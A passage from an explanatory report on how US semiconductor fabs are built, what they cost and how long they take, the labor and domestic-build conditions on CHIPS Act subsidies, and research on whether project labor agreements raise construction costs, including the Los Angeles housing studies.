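# Labor agreements, construction costs and timelines for subsidized semiconductor fabs

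## What does building a chip fab involve, and what is a project labor agreement?

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Fabs for the most advanced chips, which the industry calls leading-edge, cost tens of billions of dollars each, and governments now pay part of that cost. The United States does so mainly through a tax credit and the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion for companies that build or expand chip plants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The money comes with conditions on what construction workers earn, how contractors secure their labor and which country the plant is in. Opponents of the labor conditions say they inflate costs, while supporters say they keep large jobs on schedule. Judging either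 claim requires knowing which parts of a fab project use construction labor and how much of the total cost that labor accounts for.

### From empty site to saleable chips

*How a Fab is Built* (2023), a fact sheet from the US chipmaker Intel, describes a fab that is 70 feet tall and has four levels. One level is the cleanroom, the nearly dust-free hall where chips are made, and the other three support it. The fab contains 1,200 production machines, called tools, and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment. Memory fabs can be larger. *Draft Environmental Assessment Micron Boise*, from NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the CHIPS grants, describes a four-story plant in Idaho with a footprint of about 1.2 million square feet, half of it cleanroom.

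Before construction starts, the company needs a site and permission to build on it. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) says a fab site needs a large plot (Samsung's in Austin covers a square mile), ground free of tremors and traffic vibration, about five million gallons of water a day, as much electricity as 50,000 homes use, skilled workers nearby, good transport, and adjacent space for suppliers of gases and chemicals. Air-quality permits can take 12 to 18 months for some large projects, according to a 2017 White House report that VerWey cites. Full federal environmental impact statements averaged 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, though Congress has since exempted certain CHIPS-funded projects from that review.

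Design and permitting happen at the same time. The engineering firm Exyte, which has worked on close to 300 fabs, allows 14 to 20 months for the two together in the United States. Construction begins in month 14 of its schedule, which appears in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, so on slower projects the builders start while permits or drawings are still outstanding. Expanding an existing plant saves one to two years, according to the consulting firm BCG.

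Crews build the foundations and shell next, in the stage most like ordinary heavy construction. Equipment operators grade the site, concrete crews pour the slabs and ironworkers set the steel. Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz said in a talk covered by the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest that a large fab uses 785,000 cubic yards of concrete, 83,000 tons of steel reinforcement and 5,600 miles of cabling, which electricians pull later. The shell stage has no firm duration because crews often begin fitting out one part of the building while others are still enclosing the rest.

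Fit-out turns the shell into a cleanroom with working utilities. Contractors divide fab construction into phases in different ways. Writing for SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, Joycelyn Yue of the builder Skanska lists core and shell, fit-out, and tool installation. Wachsnicht (2022), in *Closing The Loop*, also has three phases, but puts the shell and its supporting infrastructure into a "base build" and has a separate phase for process lateral systems, the branch lines that carry utilities toward the tools. The tolerances are very tight. Exyte's *How a semiconductor fab becomes real* describes air kept within a thousandth of a degree of its set temperature and humidity kept within tenths of a percent.

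Most workers at this stage are electricians, pipefitters and welders, who need training in contamination control as well as their trade skills. A large project can have around 10,000 people on site in a day. Yue considers skilled labor a tighter constraint on the current building boom than capital or technology, partly because data centers compete for the same electricians. Fit-out ends when the building is ready for equipment. Exyte reports that the two main buildings of a plant it built for Siltronic, a maker of blank silicon wafers, reached that point in 18 and 22 months. That plant makes no chips, so these figures are only a rough guide to how long shell and fit-out take together in a fab.

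During tool installation, crews move the chipmaking machines into the finished building and connect them. Blaschitz's large fab holds 2,000 tools with about 50 connections each, or about 100,000 in all, for power, gas, chemicals, water, exhaust and data. One model of machine, which prints circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, ships in 40 freight containers. Electricians and pipefitters work beside technicians from the machine makers, and this combination of skills is rare. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads contract chipmaking, said in 2023 that it did not have enough workers in Arizona with the expertise to install equipment.

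Engineers use the first wafers as tests to tune hundreds of process steps and raise the yield, the share of chips that work. The building trades have little role in this stage. Volume production, the regular output of saleable chips, starts once the yield is good enough, though the fab may still be far from full capacity. NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC AZ* (2024) estimated that TSMC's first Arizona fab would reach 50 to 70 percent of its intended capacity if the company ran only the tools already operating by April 2024.

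### Why construction times disagree

Published figures for how long a fab takes to build range from 18 months to five years. Some of that range reflects real differences between projects, but much of it arises because sources use different start and end points.

In November 2025, two outlets read the same environmental statement for Micron's planned fab near Clay, New York, and reported different construction times. Tom's Hardware (2025) reported that construction would take about two years, starting in late 2026 and finishing in 2028, with the fab online around 2030. The Central New York Business Journal reported that it would take more than four years, from the second quarter of 2026 to the third quarter of 2030. The most likely explanation is that the shorter figure covers only the building, while the longer one includes the tools. If so, Micron allows roughly two years for installing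 tools and running test wafers, about as long as for the building.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte, Siltronic plant | Start of project | Ready for equipment | 18 and 22 months |
| VerWey, 635 new-site fabs worldwide, 1990–2020 | Start of construction | Production | 682 days on average |
| Tom's Hardware, Exyte's US schedule | Start of construction | Able to start wafers | 24 months |
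| Semiconductor Digest, Exyte's US schedule | Permits and design | Able to start wafers | 38 months |
| Intel, typical fab | Not stated | "Complete" | 3 to 4 years |
| The Central New York Business Journal, Micron's first fab at Clay | Start of construction | End of construction, probably with tools | Just over 4 years |

VerWey's average of 682 days, a little under two years, is also shorter than the others because it covers three decades of fabs of every size, many of them much smaller and simpler than today's leading-edge plants. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* gives three to five years, which differs from another Intel estimate for what seems to be the same typical fab.

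It therefore helps to distinguish five milestones: groundbreaking, shell complete, ready for equipment, first wafers, and volume production. Volume production is the one that shows when chips will reach customers, and a company can truthfully announce that a fab is "complete" two years before then. Construction labor rules, including union agreements, can directly affect only the work from groundbreaking until crews have connected the last tool, not air permitting or yield. That work takes at most 24 of the 38 months in Exyte's US schedule.

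### Where the money goes

Most of the cost of a fab is machinery. Blaschitz put the total for a leading-edge fab at more than $20 billion, with the building accounting for $4 billion to $6 billion, or 20 to 30 percent. Quartz (2026) gives the same share, while VerWey gives a wider range of 20 to 40 percent. The rest is spent on tools. A single extreme-ultraviolet machine costs more than $150 million, and BCG estimates the next generation at about twice that. Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, argues that the $20 billion total is out of date and that a new leading-edge fab now costs $55 billion or more. If tool costs have risen faster than building costs, the building's share has shrunk.

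Concrete and steel account for less of the building's cost than one might expect. Quartz, drawing on the newsletter Construction Physics, reports that services such as air handling, exhaust and ultra-pure water make up close to two-thirds of the facility's cost. Yue puts mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems at only about 25 percent of total construction cost. The two sources probably define these categories differently, with one including process piping and water treatment and the other excluding them, but neither gives enough detail to be sure.

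Labor accounts for an estimated half of the cost of a fab's building. Blaschitz gives 30 to 40 million work hours for a large fab. At an assumed $60 to $80 an hour for wages, benefits and payroll taxes, which is reasonable for skilled American trades, labor costs the contractor between $1.8 billion and $3.2 billion. The middle of that range, about $2.5 billion, is half of a $5 billion building and an eighth of a $20 billion fab. Materials, building equipment and contractors' overheads make up the other half of the building's cost. The estimate is rough because Blaschitz's hours may include tool hookup, which some companies book under equipment, and he did not tie his figures to one country.

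Rough as it is, it puts a ceiling on what a labor rule can add directly. The addition to the total is labor's share multiplied by the rise in labor cost:

$$\text{increase in total cost} = \text{labor share} \times \text{increase in labor cost}$$

If labor is one-eighth of a fab's cost, a rule that made labor 20 percent more expensive would add 2.5 percent to the total, or about $500 million. Even if the rule raised the cost of the whole building by 20 percent, materials included, the total would rise by 4 to 6 percent using Blaschitz's shares, and by 8 percent at the top of VerWey's range. These increases are too small for construction wages to be the reason a fab's total cost doubled.

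This ceiling does not limit the cost of delay. A company with $15 billion of idle machines and an 8 percent annual cost of capital loses $100 million a month, before counting lost sales. On these assumptions, a five-month delay costs as much as $500 million in added wages, so a labor rule that added that much to the wage bill would pay for itself if it brought production forward by five months. The true capital charge is lower because the machines arrive over many months, but lost sales add to the cost of delay. A labor agreement's effect on a fab's schedule may well matter more than its effect on the wage bill.

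### What a project labor agreement contains

A project labor agreement (PLA) is a collective agreement with building unions, signed before hiring, that sets terms for all contractors on one construction project. It lasts only as long as the project does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project Labor Agreements* (2012). In most industries, an employer may not recognize a union before there are workers to choose one, but Section 8(f) of the National Labor Relations Act makes an exception for construction. Congress took into account that building jobs are short and that bargaining after hiring is difficult, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project Labor Agreements and Executive Order 14063* (2026).

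Most PLAs share the same core terms. The contractors recognize the signing unions as representatives of the workers on the site and hire most of their manual workers through union hiring halls, the offices from which a local union refers members to jobs. Wages, benefits, shifts, overtime and holidays follow one set of terms, so that pipefitters and electricians who depend on each other's work keep the same hours. The unions promise not to strike, and the contractors promise not to lock workers out. Disputes go through a fixed procedure that ends in a binding decision, usually by an arbitrator.

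Ormiston and Duncan, in *Project Labor Agreements*, present the agreement as an exchange. The owner gets reliable access to skilled labor, matched schedules and protection from stoppages, and the unions get to refer workers to the project. Non-union contractors object most to the hiring clause, because a firm that has spent years assembling its own crew may have to replace much of it with workers from the union hall.

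The federal government requires less of a PLA than many descriptions suggest. FAR's *52.222-34 Project Labor Agreement* (2024), a standard clause in federal purchasing rules, requires the agreement to bind every contractor and subcontractor on the project, prohibit strikes and lockouts, and provide prompt, binding procedures for disputes. The agreement must also let non-union firms compete for the work. The clause does not mention hiring halls or set wages. Those terms are negotiated with the unions, which is one reason two PLAs can have quite different effects on cost.

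The alternative is the open shop, in which contractors need not be unionized or hire through unions. Build America Local, a campaign against government PLA mandates, says that contractors without union ties employ almost 90 percent of American construction workers. That figure covers the whole industry, including house builders, so it is weak evidence of who can weld high-purity gas lines. Even without a government requirement, not every fab would be built open shop. Ormiston and Duncan name Intel among the large companies that use PLAs on their private projects. A requirement adds no cost if the owner would have signed a PLA anyway.

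A PLA is easy to confuse with an ordinary union contract, which usually covers one trade and a group of employers across all their jobs in an area for a fixed number of years. A long project can outlast such a contract, and if the electricians' contract expires during fit-out, they can strike. A PLA covers all the signing trades on a single site, and its strike ban holds even when the same unions are on strike elsewhere in the city.

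A prevailing-wage rule sets a legal minimum for pay and does much less than a project labor agreement. The federal rule comes from the Davis-Bacon Act of 1931. For CHIPS projects, NIST says contractors must pay laborers and mechanics at least the wages that prevail on similar construction in the locality, as the Secretary of Labor determines them. In most cases the builder looks up the rate in a published wage determination. *Davis-Bacon and Related Acts and CHIPS and Science Act*, from CHIPS for America, explains how applicants should select one. The rule doesn't require a hiring hall or ban strikes, and an open-shop contractor can comply without dealing with a union.

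The measured cost of a PLA depends on whether the project already has to pay prevailing wages. If it does, part of what the PLA would have added to the wage bill is there with or without the agreement. The PLA's own cost premium (the percentage by which one way of building costs more than another) then comes only from its hiring rules, its work rules, and any pay above the prevailing wage. CHIPS-funded fabs must pay prevailing wages with or without a PLA, while CHIPS for America's *Principles for Engagement with CHIPS Applicants During Due Diligence Phase* (2024) treats a PLA as one of several ways to reduce the risk of delay.

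### Two meanings of "domestic"

People debating subsidies also use "domestic" for two separate conditions. A domestic build requirement ties a subsidy, tax credit or tariff relief to building the fab in the United States. The CHIPS grants have this requirement, since the law funds facilities and equipment "in the United States". A domestic content rule requires that the steel and other construction materials be made in the United States.

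A build requirement can affect costs by orders of magnitude more than a content rule. It exposes the company to all the differences between an American site and a foreign one, from permits and wages to the experience of local contractors, while a content rule changes the price and delivery time of particular materials. The 83,000 tons of steel in Blaschitz's large fab would cost $166 million even at an assumed and generous price of $2,000 a ton. A 25 percent premium for American steel would add about $40 million, or 0.2 percent of a $20 billion project. A content rule covering switchgear, pumps and pipe fittings would cost more, and could cause delays if American factories had long backlogs. Neither condition, as defined here, requires American-made tools, so a fab in Arizona that prints its chips with Dutch lithography machines still counts as a domestic build.

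## Which labor and domestic-build conditions come with US fab subsidies?

The two federal subsidies for fabs, CHIPS awards and the investment tax credit, both require the facility to be in the United States, but only the awards have labor conditions. A CHIPS award, which is a grant or loan from the Department of Commerce, requires the company to pay prevailing wages. Commerce also urged applicants to sign project labor agreements (PLAs) but accepted a substitute. The tax credit is usually worth more than the award.

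| Condition | CHIPS award | Investment tax credit |
|---|---|---|
| US site | Yes, by statute | Yes |
| Prevailing wages | Yes, by statute | No |
| PLA | Encouraged, with a workforce continuity plan as the alternative | No |
| American-made steel and construction materials | Commerce asks about plans and weighs them | No |
| Childcare plan | Yes for requests above $150 million, though some awards later dropped it | No |
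| Deadline | Completion by a date in the award, except for Intel since August 2025 | Construction must begin by the end of 2026 |

### What Congress required

One sentence in the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives* applies section 3212 of title 42 to every construction project that receives CHIPS money. Section 3212 comes from a 1965 public works law and incorporates the Davis-Bacon wage rule, according to *Prevailing Wages and More* (2023), a guide to the CHIPS Act by the law firm Jones Day. The firm expected the government to enforce all Davis-Bacon obligations, not only the wage rates, as another federal agency had done under the 2009 stimulus law.

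The wage rule covers far more construction than the grant pays for. Commerce applied it to work "funded in whole or in part" by an award, and NIST's *Funding Opportunity* (2023), a set of answers for applicants, put most grants at 5 to 15 percent of a project's capital cost. A company that accepts a grant for a tenth of a fab therefore owes prevailing wages on the whole construction project. That includes work its contractors finished before the award, which created an administrative problem.

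CHIPS money may not go toward a facility outside the United States. Foreign companies such as TSMC and Samsung can receive awards, and recipients can still build abroad with their own money. The main exception is China and other "countries of concern", where a recipient may not materially expand its chipmaking capacity for ten years except to make older kinds of chips.

Congress also required Commerce to set target dates for starting and completing each project, and to recover the award progressively, up to the full amount, if the company misses them. Commerce can waive this penalty when the company could not have foreseen or controlled the cause of the delay. The penalty gives recipients a reason to worry about strikes and labor shortages, regardless of their views on unions.

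Applicants had to commit to worker training and to programs for economically disadvantaged people. Congress wrote nothing in the statute about project labor agreements or American-made materials.

### How hard Commerce pushed for PLAs

The Department of Commerce brought PLAs into the program with its February 2023 funding notice, *CHIPS Incentives Program*, which "strongly encourages the use of project labor agreements". Under the notice, applicants who committed to a "best-practice" agreement would generally be likely to meet Commerce's standard for a construction workforce plan. According to ENR's *Feds Outline Workforce Rules for $39B in Chip Plant Funding*, then-Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also distinguished between what chipmakers must do and what the government hoped they would do.

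An applicant that declined to use a project labor agreement (PLA), which bans strikes, had to persuade Commerce in some other way that work would not be interrupted. It had to submit a workforce continuity plan explaining how it would find enough skilled workers, limit the risk of labor disputes, prevent injuries, and pay enough to attract workers. One option that CHIPS for America suggested in 2024 was a target for the share of labor hours worked by registered apprentices.

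It is hard to tell how much a PLA helped an application, because Commerce judged them on six criteria without numerical scores. Economic and national security counted most, and the other five counted about equally. Reviewers considered PLA use when they assessed the construction workforce plan, which was only part of the workforce criterion. But Commerce would recommend an award only if the applicant adequately addressed every criterion, so a poor construction workforce plan could keep an otherwise good application from being recommended. A PLA was probably the safest way to avoid that.

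Commerce kept up the pressure after a company had signed preliminary terms by raising the question again during due diligence. NIST also told applicants that their commitments would become terms of the award, and that companies could lose payments or have to return money if they broke them. PLAs were optional for applicants, but a recipient that had promised one could be bound to it.

### American materials and the $35 million mandate

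Commerce asked for much less on materials. Applicants had to describe "whether and how" they would use American iron, steel and construction materials, and reviewers considered their "strength of intent" to do so as one of several items under broader impacts. Commerce's list of legal requirements for an award included Davis-Bacon, environmental law and a ban on certain telecommunications equipment, but no domestic content rule.

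The Build America, Buy America Act of 2021, a more general law, could still have applied. It requires American iron, steel, manufactured products and construction materials in infrastructure projects that receive federal assistance. In November 2022, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2022) asked Commerce to clarify whether Buy America provisions covered CHIPS recipients.

The domestic-materials requirements of the 2021 Build America, Buy America Act most likely do not apply to privately owned fabs. Federal guidance tells agencies to consider whether a project serves a public function, and a private fab that is closed to the public does not fit that description well. Commerce also weighed whether applicants intended to use American steel, which it would have had little reason to do if the law already required it. A company could still bind itself by promising in its application to use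 American materials.

The federal PLA mandate is a separate policy, Executive Order 14063, which President Biden signed in February 2022. It requires PLAs on federal construction contracts of $35 million or more unless the agency grants an exception. The mandate does not cover fabs built with CHIPS grants, because the company owns the fab and hires the builder, and the government only helps with the cost. The order lets agencies require PLAs on projects they assist, but Commerce chose to encourage them instead.

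The CHIPS notice also has a $35 million threshold, so the two policies are easy to confuse. That threshold is for a Labor Department program that monitors contractors' compliance on very large construction projects, not for project labor agreements.

The mandate stayed in force after the administration that created it left office. The Defense Department and the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, tried to drop it early in 2025, but a federal court blocked them that May. In June 2025 the White House budget office told agencies that the order still applied and explained when they could make exceptions. Later changes to the mandate would not directly affect CHIPS-funded fabs, because the mandate never covered grants.

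### The tax credit

The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service run the investment tax credit separately from the CHIPS awards. Congress set the credit at 25 percent of qualifying investment in 2022 and raised it to 35 percent in 2025, with no prevailing-wage, apprenticeship or PLA condition. The omission is conspicuous and may have been deliberate, since the clean-energy tax credits that Biden signed into law a week after the CHIPS Act reward companies for meeting wage and apprenticeship rules.

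A chipmaker that objects to the labor conditions can turn down the grant and keep the tax credit, which can be worth more. On a $20 billion fab, the 35 percent credit is worth up to $7 billion if all the spending qualifies, while a grant at NIST's usual 5 to 15 percent is worth $1 billion to $3 billion.

Few companies should want to turn down a grant because of wage costs alone. A 20 percent rise in labor costs would add $500 million to the cost of such a fab, which is half of the smallest grant in that range. Turning down the grant makes sense only if the conditions also cause long delays or the company would have received an unusually small award.

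### The argument over the conditions

A week after the funding notice came out, the open-shop campaign Build America Local (2023) published a letter to Raimondo from 17 business groups, including Associated Builders and Contractors and the US Chamber of Commerce. The groups argued that Commerce was undermining Congress by favoring PLAs, since nothing in the act favored them. They also warned that PLAs would discourage non-union contractors from bidding when the industry was short of more than half a million workers.

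Much of the groups' case concerned benefits. A non-union firm on a PLA project may have to pay into union pension and health plans while still paying into its own, and it can become liable for shortfalls in the union pension fund. The groups estimated that non-union workers on such projects lose 34 percent of their wages and benefits unless they join the union plans. They added that PLAs can shut out some unionized firms, if their contracts are with unions that did not sign the agreement.

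The statute has no project labor agreement (PLA) clause, as the groups said. But Congress told applicants to document their workforce needs and develop a strategy to meet them, which gave Commerce a reason to ask how they would staff construction.

The groups' cost evidence is harder to apply. They cited studies that found PLA mandates raised costs by 12 to 20 percent on schools and affordable housing. Those projects already paid prevailing wages, as CHIPS projects must, so the baseline is comparable. However, the studies concern government mandates on much simpler buildings, and a chipmaker that expected an increase that large could have submitted a continuity plan instead. The groups welcomed this alternative and asked whether applicants who chose it would be at a disadvantage. It appears they could be, because the review criteria included whether an applicant planned to use a PLA.

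Building unions argue that the labor shortage is a reason to use PLAs. They train apprentices and can bring in members from other regions through their hiring halls. In their view, a company with billions of dollars of machinery on order should want a reliable supply of workers and a ban on strikes. Jobs to Move America, an advocacy group allied with labor, focused more on the quality of the jobs. It counted the PLA language and the required construction workforce plan among the notice's "big wins for workers", and wanted the government to hold companies to their promises by contract.

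Unions also care about who gets the work. In 2023 Arizona's building trades council opposed TSMC's plan to bring workers from Taiwan to install equipment. The two sides reached an agreement that December. According to the Congressional Research Service, TSMC reportedly agreed to support a training program, and the unions accepted that some specialists would come from abroad.

Some commentators who supported the subsidies had a different criticism. The columnist Ezra Klein described the Biden administration's habit of adding secondary goals to its programs as "everything-bagel liberalism", and CHIPS was one of his examples. Besides the PLA language, Commerce's funding notice included questions about childcare, supplier diversity, climate plans, community investment and stock buybacks. The section of an application on broader impacts could run to 30 pages.

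Three former CHIPS office officials responded in Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?* Mike Schmidt, who led the office, said he spent hundreds of hours negotiating with companies, perhaps 30 minutes of them on childcare. Because the office judged each application as a whole and then negotiated, it could include other agencies' requests in the notice without giving them much weight later.

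Writing the notice took six months, and Schmidt attributed half of that to negotiations within the government. NASA's request that the notice cover chip investments in space was one of many. Todd Fisher, the chief investment officer, conceded that the team "didn't get it perfectly right" and that it is hard to keep other priorities out of a program with so much money.

These officials were defending their own work, and Schmidt's 30-minute figure excludes the time companies spent preparing their plans. Companies took longer to apply than the office had expected. Intel submitted its last application about six months after the notice, and nobody has separated the time it spent on social conditions from the time it spent on financial and technical material.

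The officials described Davis-Bacon and environmental review as harder to manage than childcare, because the Labor Department and the courts controlled them. Commerce could relax conditions it had written itself but could not waive those that Congress had put in the statute. If the officials are right, the conditions that drew the most ridicule were among the easiest to satisfy.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

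President Trump told Congress in March 2025 to get rid of the CHIPS Act, arguing that tariffs were a better way to bring fabs to the United States. His administration kept the program but renegotiated its terms. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said an award of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate than the existing shares. TSMC and Micron got below that level by raising their planned investment, and Micron received another $275 million from Commerce. Samsung's award is still 12.8 percent of the $37 billion it expected to spend. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that Commerce had publicly cut or withdrawn.

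Commerce amended the awards of 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. Nine companies agreed to changes in their workforce activities, including the removal of childcare requirements and more freedom in how they spend training money. Commerce also dropped profit-sharing terms for two projects and revised them for another. None of the amendments GAO describes concerns project labor agreements or prevailing wages.

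Intel's amendment went much further. In August 2025 the government took a 9.9 percent stake in the company, worth $8.9 billion at the time, in exchange for funding that included its CHIPS award. Commerce removed every milestone Intel had not yet reached and agreed to treat all six of its projects as complete once the company had spent $7.865 billion, the full amount of the award, on eligible costs. Because Intel had already spent that much, Commerce declared the projects complete the day it amended the award, whether or not the fabs were finished.

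Intel no longer has to report progress on the milestones that Commerce removed. The statutory penalty for delay also no longer has any practical effect on Intel, because its projects officially count as complete. The government now stands to gain as a shareholder if Intel succeeds, but it gave up the more direct tool of withholding money until a fab reaches a particular stage.

Equity has since become part of other awards. In setting the amounts of its newest awards, Commerce considered for the first time how much stock each company would provide. USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, gave the government stock worth $277 million in return for a grant of the same size.

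The federal government has fewer opportunities left to attach labor conditions to future fabs. By July 2026 Commerce had awarded about 89 percent of the $35.5 billion available for the program, and Congress had provided no funding beyond fiscal year 2026. The tax credit is open only to projects that begin construction by the end of 2026, so companies have a reason to break ground early even if their designs or workforce plans are not ready.

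Tariff relief gives companies an incentive to build in the United States without a grant. Under the US-Taiwan trade deal announced in January 2026, a Taiwanese company building American fabs can import some chips free of the national-security tariff on semiconductors. During a government-approved construction period, it can import up to 2.5 times the capacity it is adding. Once the fab is complete, the allowance falls to 1.5 times the new capacity. The allowance depends on how much capacity the company builds, regardless of what it pays its construction workers or whether they belong to a union.

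## Do project labor agreements raise construction costs?

For a CHIPS recipient, the cost of a project labor agreement is whatever it adds to the prevailing wages the company already owes. Nobody has measured this added cost for a fab. Economists have mostly studied schools and subsidized apartments, because governments pay for many of them and keep cost records. When Ormiston and Duncan reviewed the research in 2022, they knew of no study that covered a sample of very large public projects such as power plants and bridges. Published estimates for schools and apartments range from no effect to increases of 20 percent or more, and many of the researchers had backing from one side of the dispute.

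### How a PLA could change costs

Opponents argue mainly that PLAs reduce competition. If the hiring rules discourage non-union contractors from bidding, the owner could lose its lowest bidder, and the remaining firms could charge more because they have fewer rivals.

A PLA can also raise pay above the prevailing wage, through extra money for travel, holidays and overtime. Congress's audit office found that average wages at a Department of Energy site in Idaho were about 20 percent higher under a PLA adopted in the mid-1980s than before it, when only a prevailing-wage rule applied. This was a before-and-after comparison, so ordinary wage growth may explain some of the increase.

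Work rules can add hours or put higher-paid workers on simple tasks. On a union job, for instance, an apprentice or a fully trained tradesperson may carry materials that a lower-paid helper would carry on an open-shop site.

Business groups complained to Commerce about double benefit payments. The Truth About PLAs (2024), published by a campaign against PLA mandates, estimates that these payments raise costs by 35 percent for a non-union firm that keeps its existing workers. Union contractors on the same site don't have this expense, so the effect on the whole project depends on how much of the work non-union firms do.

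A project labor agreement may save money by giving the owner matched work schedules, a supply of labor and a ban on strikes. Union apprenticeships may also lower costs by training workers to a common standard.

Higher wages can also offset part of their own cost, because contractors who must pay more per hour choose workers more carefully and use more machinery. That makes productivity figures hard to interpret. Union crews may get more done per hour partly because higher wages led their employers to hire more capable workers, and the project can still cost more than it would have at lower wages.

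### Supportive housing in Los Angeles

The most thoroughly studied PLA covers a housing program in Los Angeles. In 2016 the city's voters approved Proposition HHH, a $1.2 billion bond issue to help fund supportive housing, which combines permanent apartments with services for people who have been homeless. About 18 months later the city council attached a PLA to projects with 65 or more units. All HHH developers had to pay prevailing wages anyway, as CHIPS recipients do, so researchers can use the program to measure how much a PLA adds to costs beyond those wages. The agreement also set goals for hiring local and disadvantaged workers, and estimates of its effect include any cost of pursuing them.

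Ward (2021), in *The Effects of Project Labor Agreements on the Production of Affordable Housing*, studied the program for the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, with funding from a Lowy family gift. Ward found that developers limited the size of their buildings to avoid the PLA. Of 98 new HHH buildings, 22 had between 60 and 64 units, and 15 of those had exactly 64. Only one had between 65 and 69. Buildings of 50 to 64 units made up more than 45 percent of HHH projects but less than 10 percent of similar Los Angeles projects without HHH money.

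Most of these developers were nonprofits with capped fees, so they had less reason than a commercial builder to worry about lost profit. Ward suggests that they wanted to avoid uncertainty about costs and timing, or that a more expensive project would have exceeded the limits of their other funding. Both explanations imply that they expected the PLA to be a burden, but neither shows that it would have been one.

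Estimating the cost was harder, because large apartment buildings usually cost less per unit than small ones. Ward fitted one line relating cost to size for buildings below 65 units and another for larger buildings, then measured the jump between the lines at 65 units. He did this for HHH projects and for projects outside the program, where no HHH agreement applied, and took the difference:

$$\text{PLA effect} = \text{jump at 65 units (HHH)} - \text{jump at 65 units (other projects)}$$

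The model also adjusted for the number of stories, the mix of apartment sizes, parking, elevators, the applicable wage scale and the year. In Ward's preferred version, which used 86 projects, the PLA added $43,344 per unit to construction costs, or 14.5 percent. The standard error was $20,914, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about $2,000 to $84,000, or roughly 1 to 28 percent. An alternative version using the logarithm of cost gave a more precise estimate, an increase of about 21 percent.

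Few of the buildings were finished in 2021, so Ward had to use developers' cost estimates. Comparing projects on either side of a cutoff also works less well when developers can choose a side, and developers here plainly kept projects below it to avoid the PLA. Those who built larger projects anyway may have had unusual sites or unusual confidence in their budgets. Ward acknowledged the problem and tested the effect of leaving out buildings of 64 to 74 units, which raised the estimate by only 8 percent. That suggests buildings close to the cutoff didn't distort the result much, but it doesn't show that developers of much larger buildings were typical.

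### Why Berkeley and RAND disagreed

Lopezlira and Farmand (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Project Labor Agreements*, repeated the analysis with the actual costs of completed projects. They found no statistically significant effect and concluded that the PLA "did not lead to a per-unit cost increase". They work at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, which conducts research and training for working people, and their note does not name an outside funder.

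Their results do not support that conclusion. They estimated that the PLA added $172,300 per unit across 75 projects, or $109,000 across 67 projects after they removed the largest and smallest. Both estimates are far above Ward's $43,344, but neither was statistically significant because the standard errors were so large ($113,100 and $100,200). The 95 percent interval around the lower estimate runs from a saving of about $87,000 to an increase of about $305,000, which is compatible with no effect, with Ward's estimate, and with an increase several times larger than Ward's.

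The Berkeley results are imprecise because the model estimated 24 separate effects, plus a constant, from at most 75 buildings. It also used total development cost, which includes land, design, financing and other items that vary for reasons unrelated to construction labor.

In August 2024, Ward updated his RAND study of the program with actual total development costs and estimated that the PLA had added $92,700 per unit, or 21 percent. He also traced the Berkeley result to errors in the researchers' source of cost data. When he corrected or excluded the faulty entries, the effect in the Berkeley analysis became highly significant. *Independent Study Confirms Project Labor Agreements Increase Costs* (2024), a post by The Truth About PLAs, a campaign against PLA mandates, quotes the RAND update at length.

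The update's figures of $92,700 and 21 percent do not quite match, because $92,700 is 16 percent of the comparison projects' average cost of $585,000 per unit. The 21 percent may come from a logarithmic model like the one in the 2021 study. Either percentage is well above Ward's original 2021 estimate, which was 14.5 percent of construction cost, or about 9 percent of total development cost.

Budget overruns probably account for much of the change. Projects under the PLA finished an average of $25,000 per unit above their original estimates, while the smaller HHH projects finished $8,000 below theirs. If Ward's two estimates in dollars are comparable, this $33,000 gap is about two-thirds of the difference between them. Some of the gap may be due to size, since larger buildings generally take longer to build and would have been more exposed to the rapid price increases of 2021 and 2022. Ward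 also found that projects took longer to complete under the PLA, which would add to interest and overhead. *The High Cost of Producing Multifamily Housing in California*, which uses data on more than 140 completed projects, also links longer timelines with higher costs.

Together, the HHH studies are good evidence that this PLA raised costs, but they don't establish by how much. Ward's main estimates fall between a 9 and 21 percent increase in total development cost. The Berkeley note gives no reason to expect a smaller figure.

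The reason for such a large effect is less clear. If labor were a third of construction cost, labor costs would have to rise by more than 40 percent to produce a 14.5 percent increase, on projects that already paid union-level wages. Work rules alone are unlikely to do that. More plausibly, the PLA replaced low-cost residential builders with commercial contractors that had higher overheads and margins. Ward did not test this explanation, but it matters for fabs because residential builders do not build them.

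### An earlier agreement with a different result

Los Angeles had used PLAs on subsidized housing before. Starting in 2008, its redevelopment agency required them on projects of 75 or more units that received its larger subsidies. Some observers predicted that the requirement would raise construction costs by as much as 10 percent.

In *Did PLAs on LA Affordable Housing Projects Raise Construction Costs?*, Philips and Littlehale (2015) compared nine buildings built under a project labor agreement (PLA) with 121 others in Los Angeles County. Philips taught economics at the University of Utah, which published the paper, and Littlehale was an analyst for a carpenters' union. The PLA buildings cost $171 per square foot, compared with $168 for all the others and $174 for the others that paid prevailing wages. Philips and Littlehale also matched each PLA building with the four most similar projects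 and again found no significant difference.

The PLA buildings cost about $177,000 per apartment, compared with $226,000 for the others, but a disproportionate number of the PLA buildings were senior housing. Among senior housing alone, the gap fell to $15,700 and was no longer statistically significant.

The study's main weakness is that it includes only nine PLA projects, whose costs varied a good deal. That is probably too few to rule out the 10 percent increase that critics had predicted. The study does make it harder to treat the HHH result as a general rule for housing, since a similar agreement in the same city produced no visible premium a few years earlier. The recession may partly explain the difference, because contractors short of work in 2010 had more incentive to accept unfamiliar terms than busy contractors did in 2019.

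### Schools

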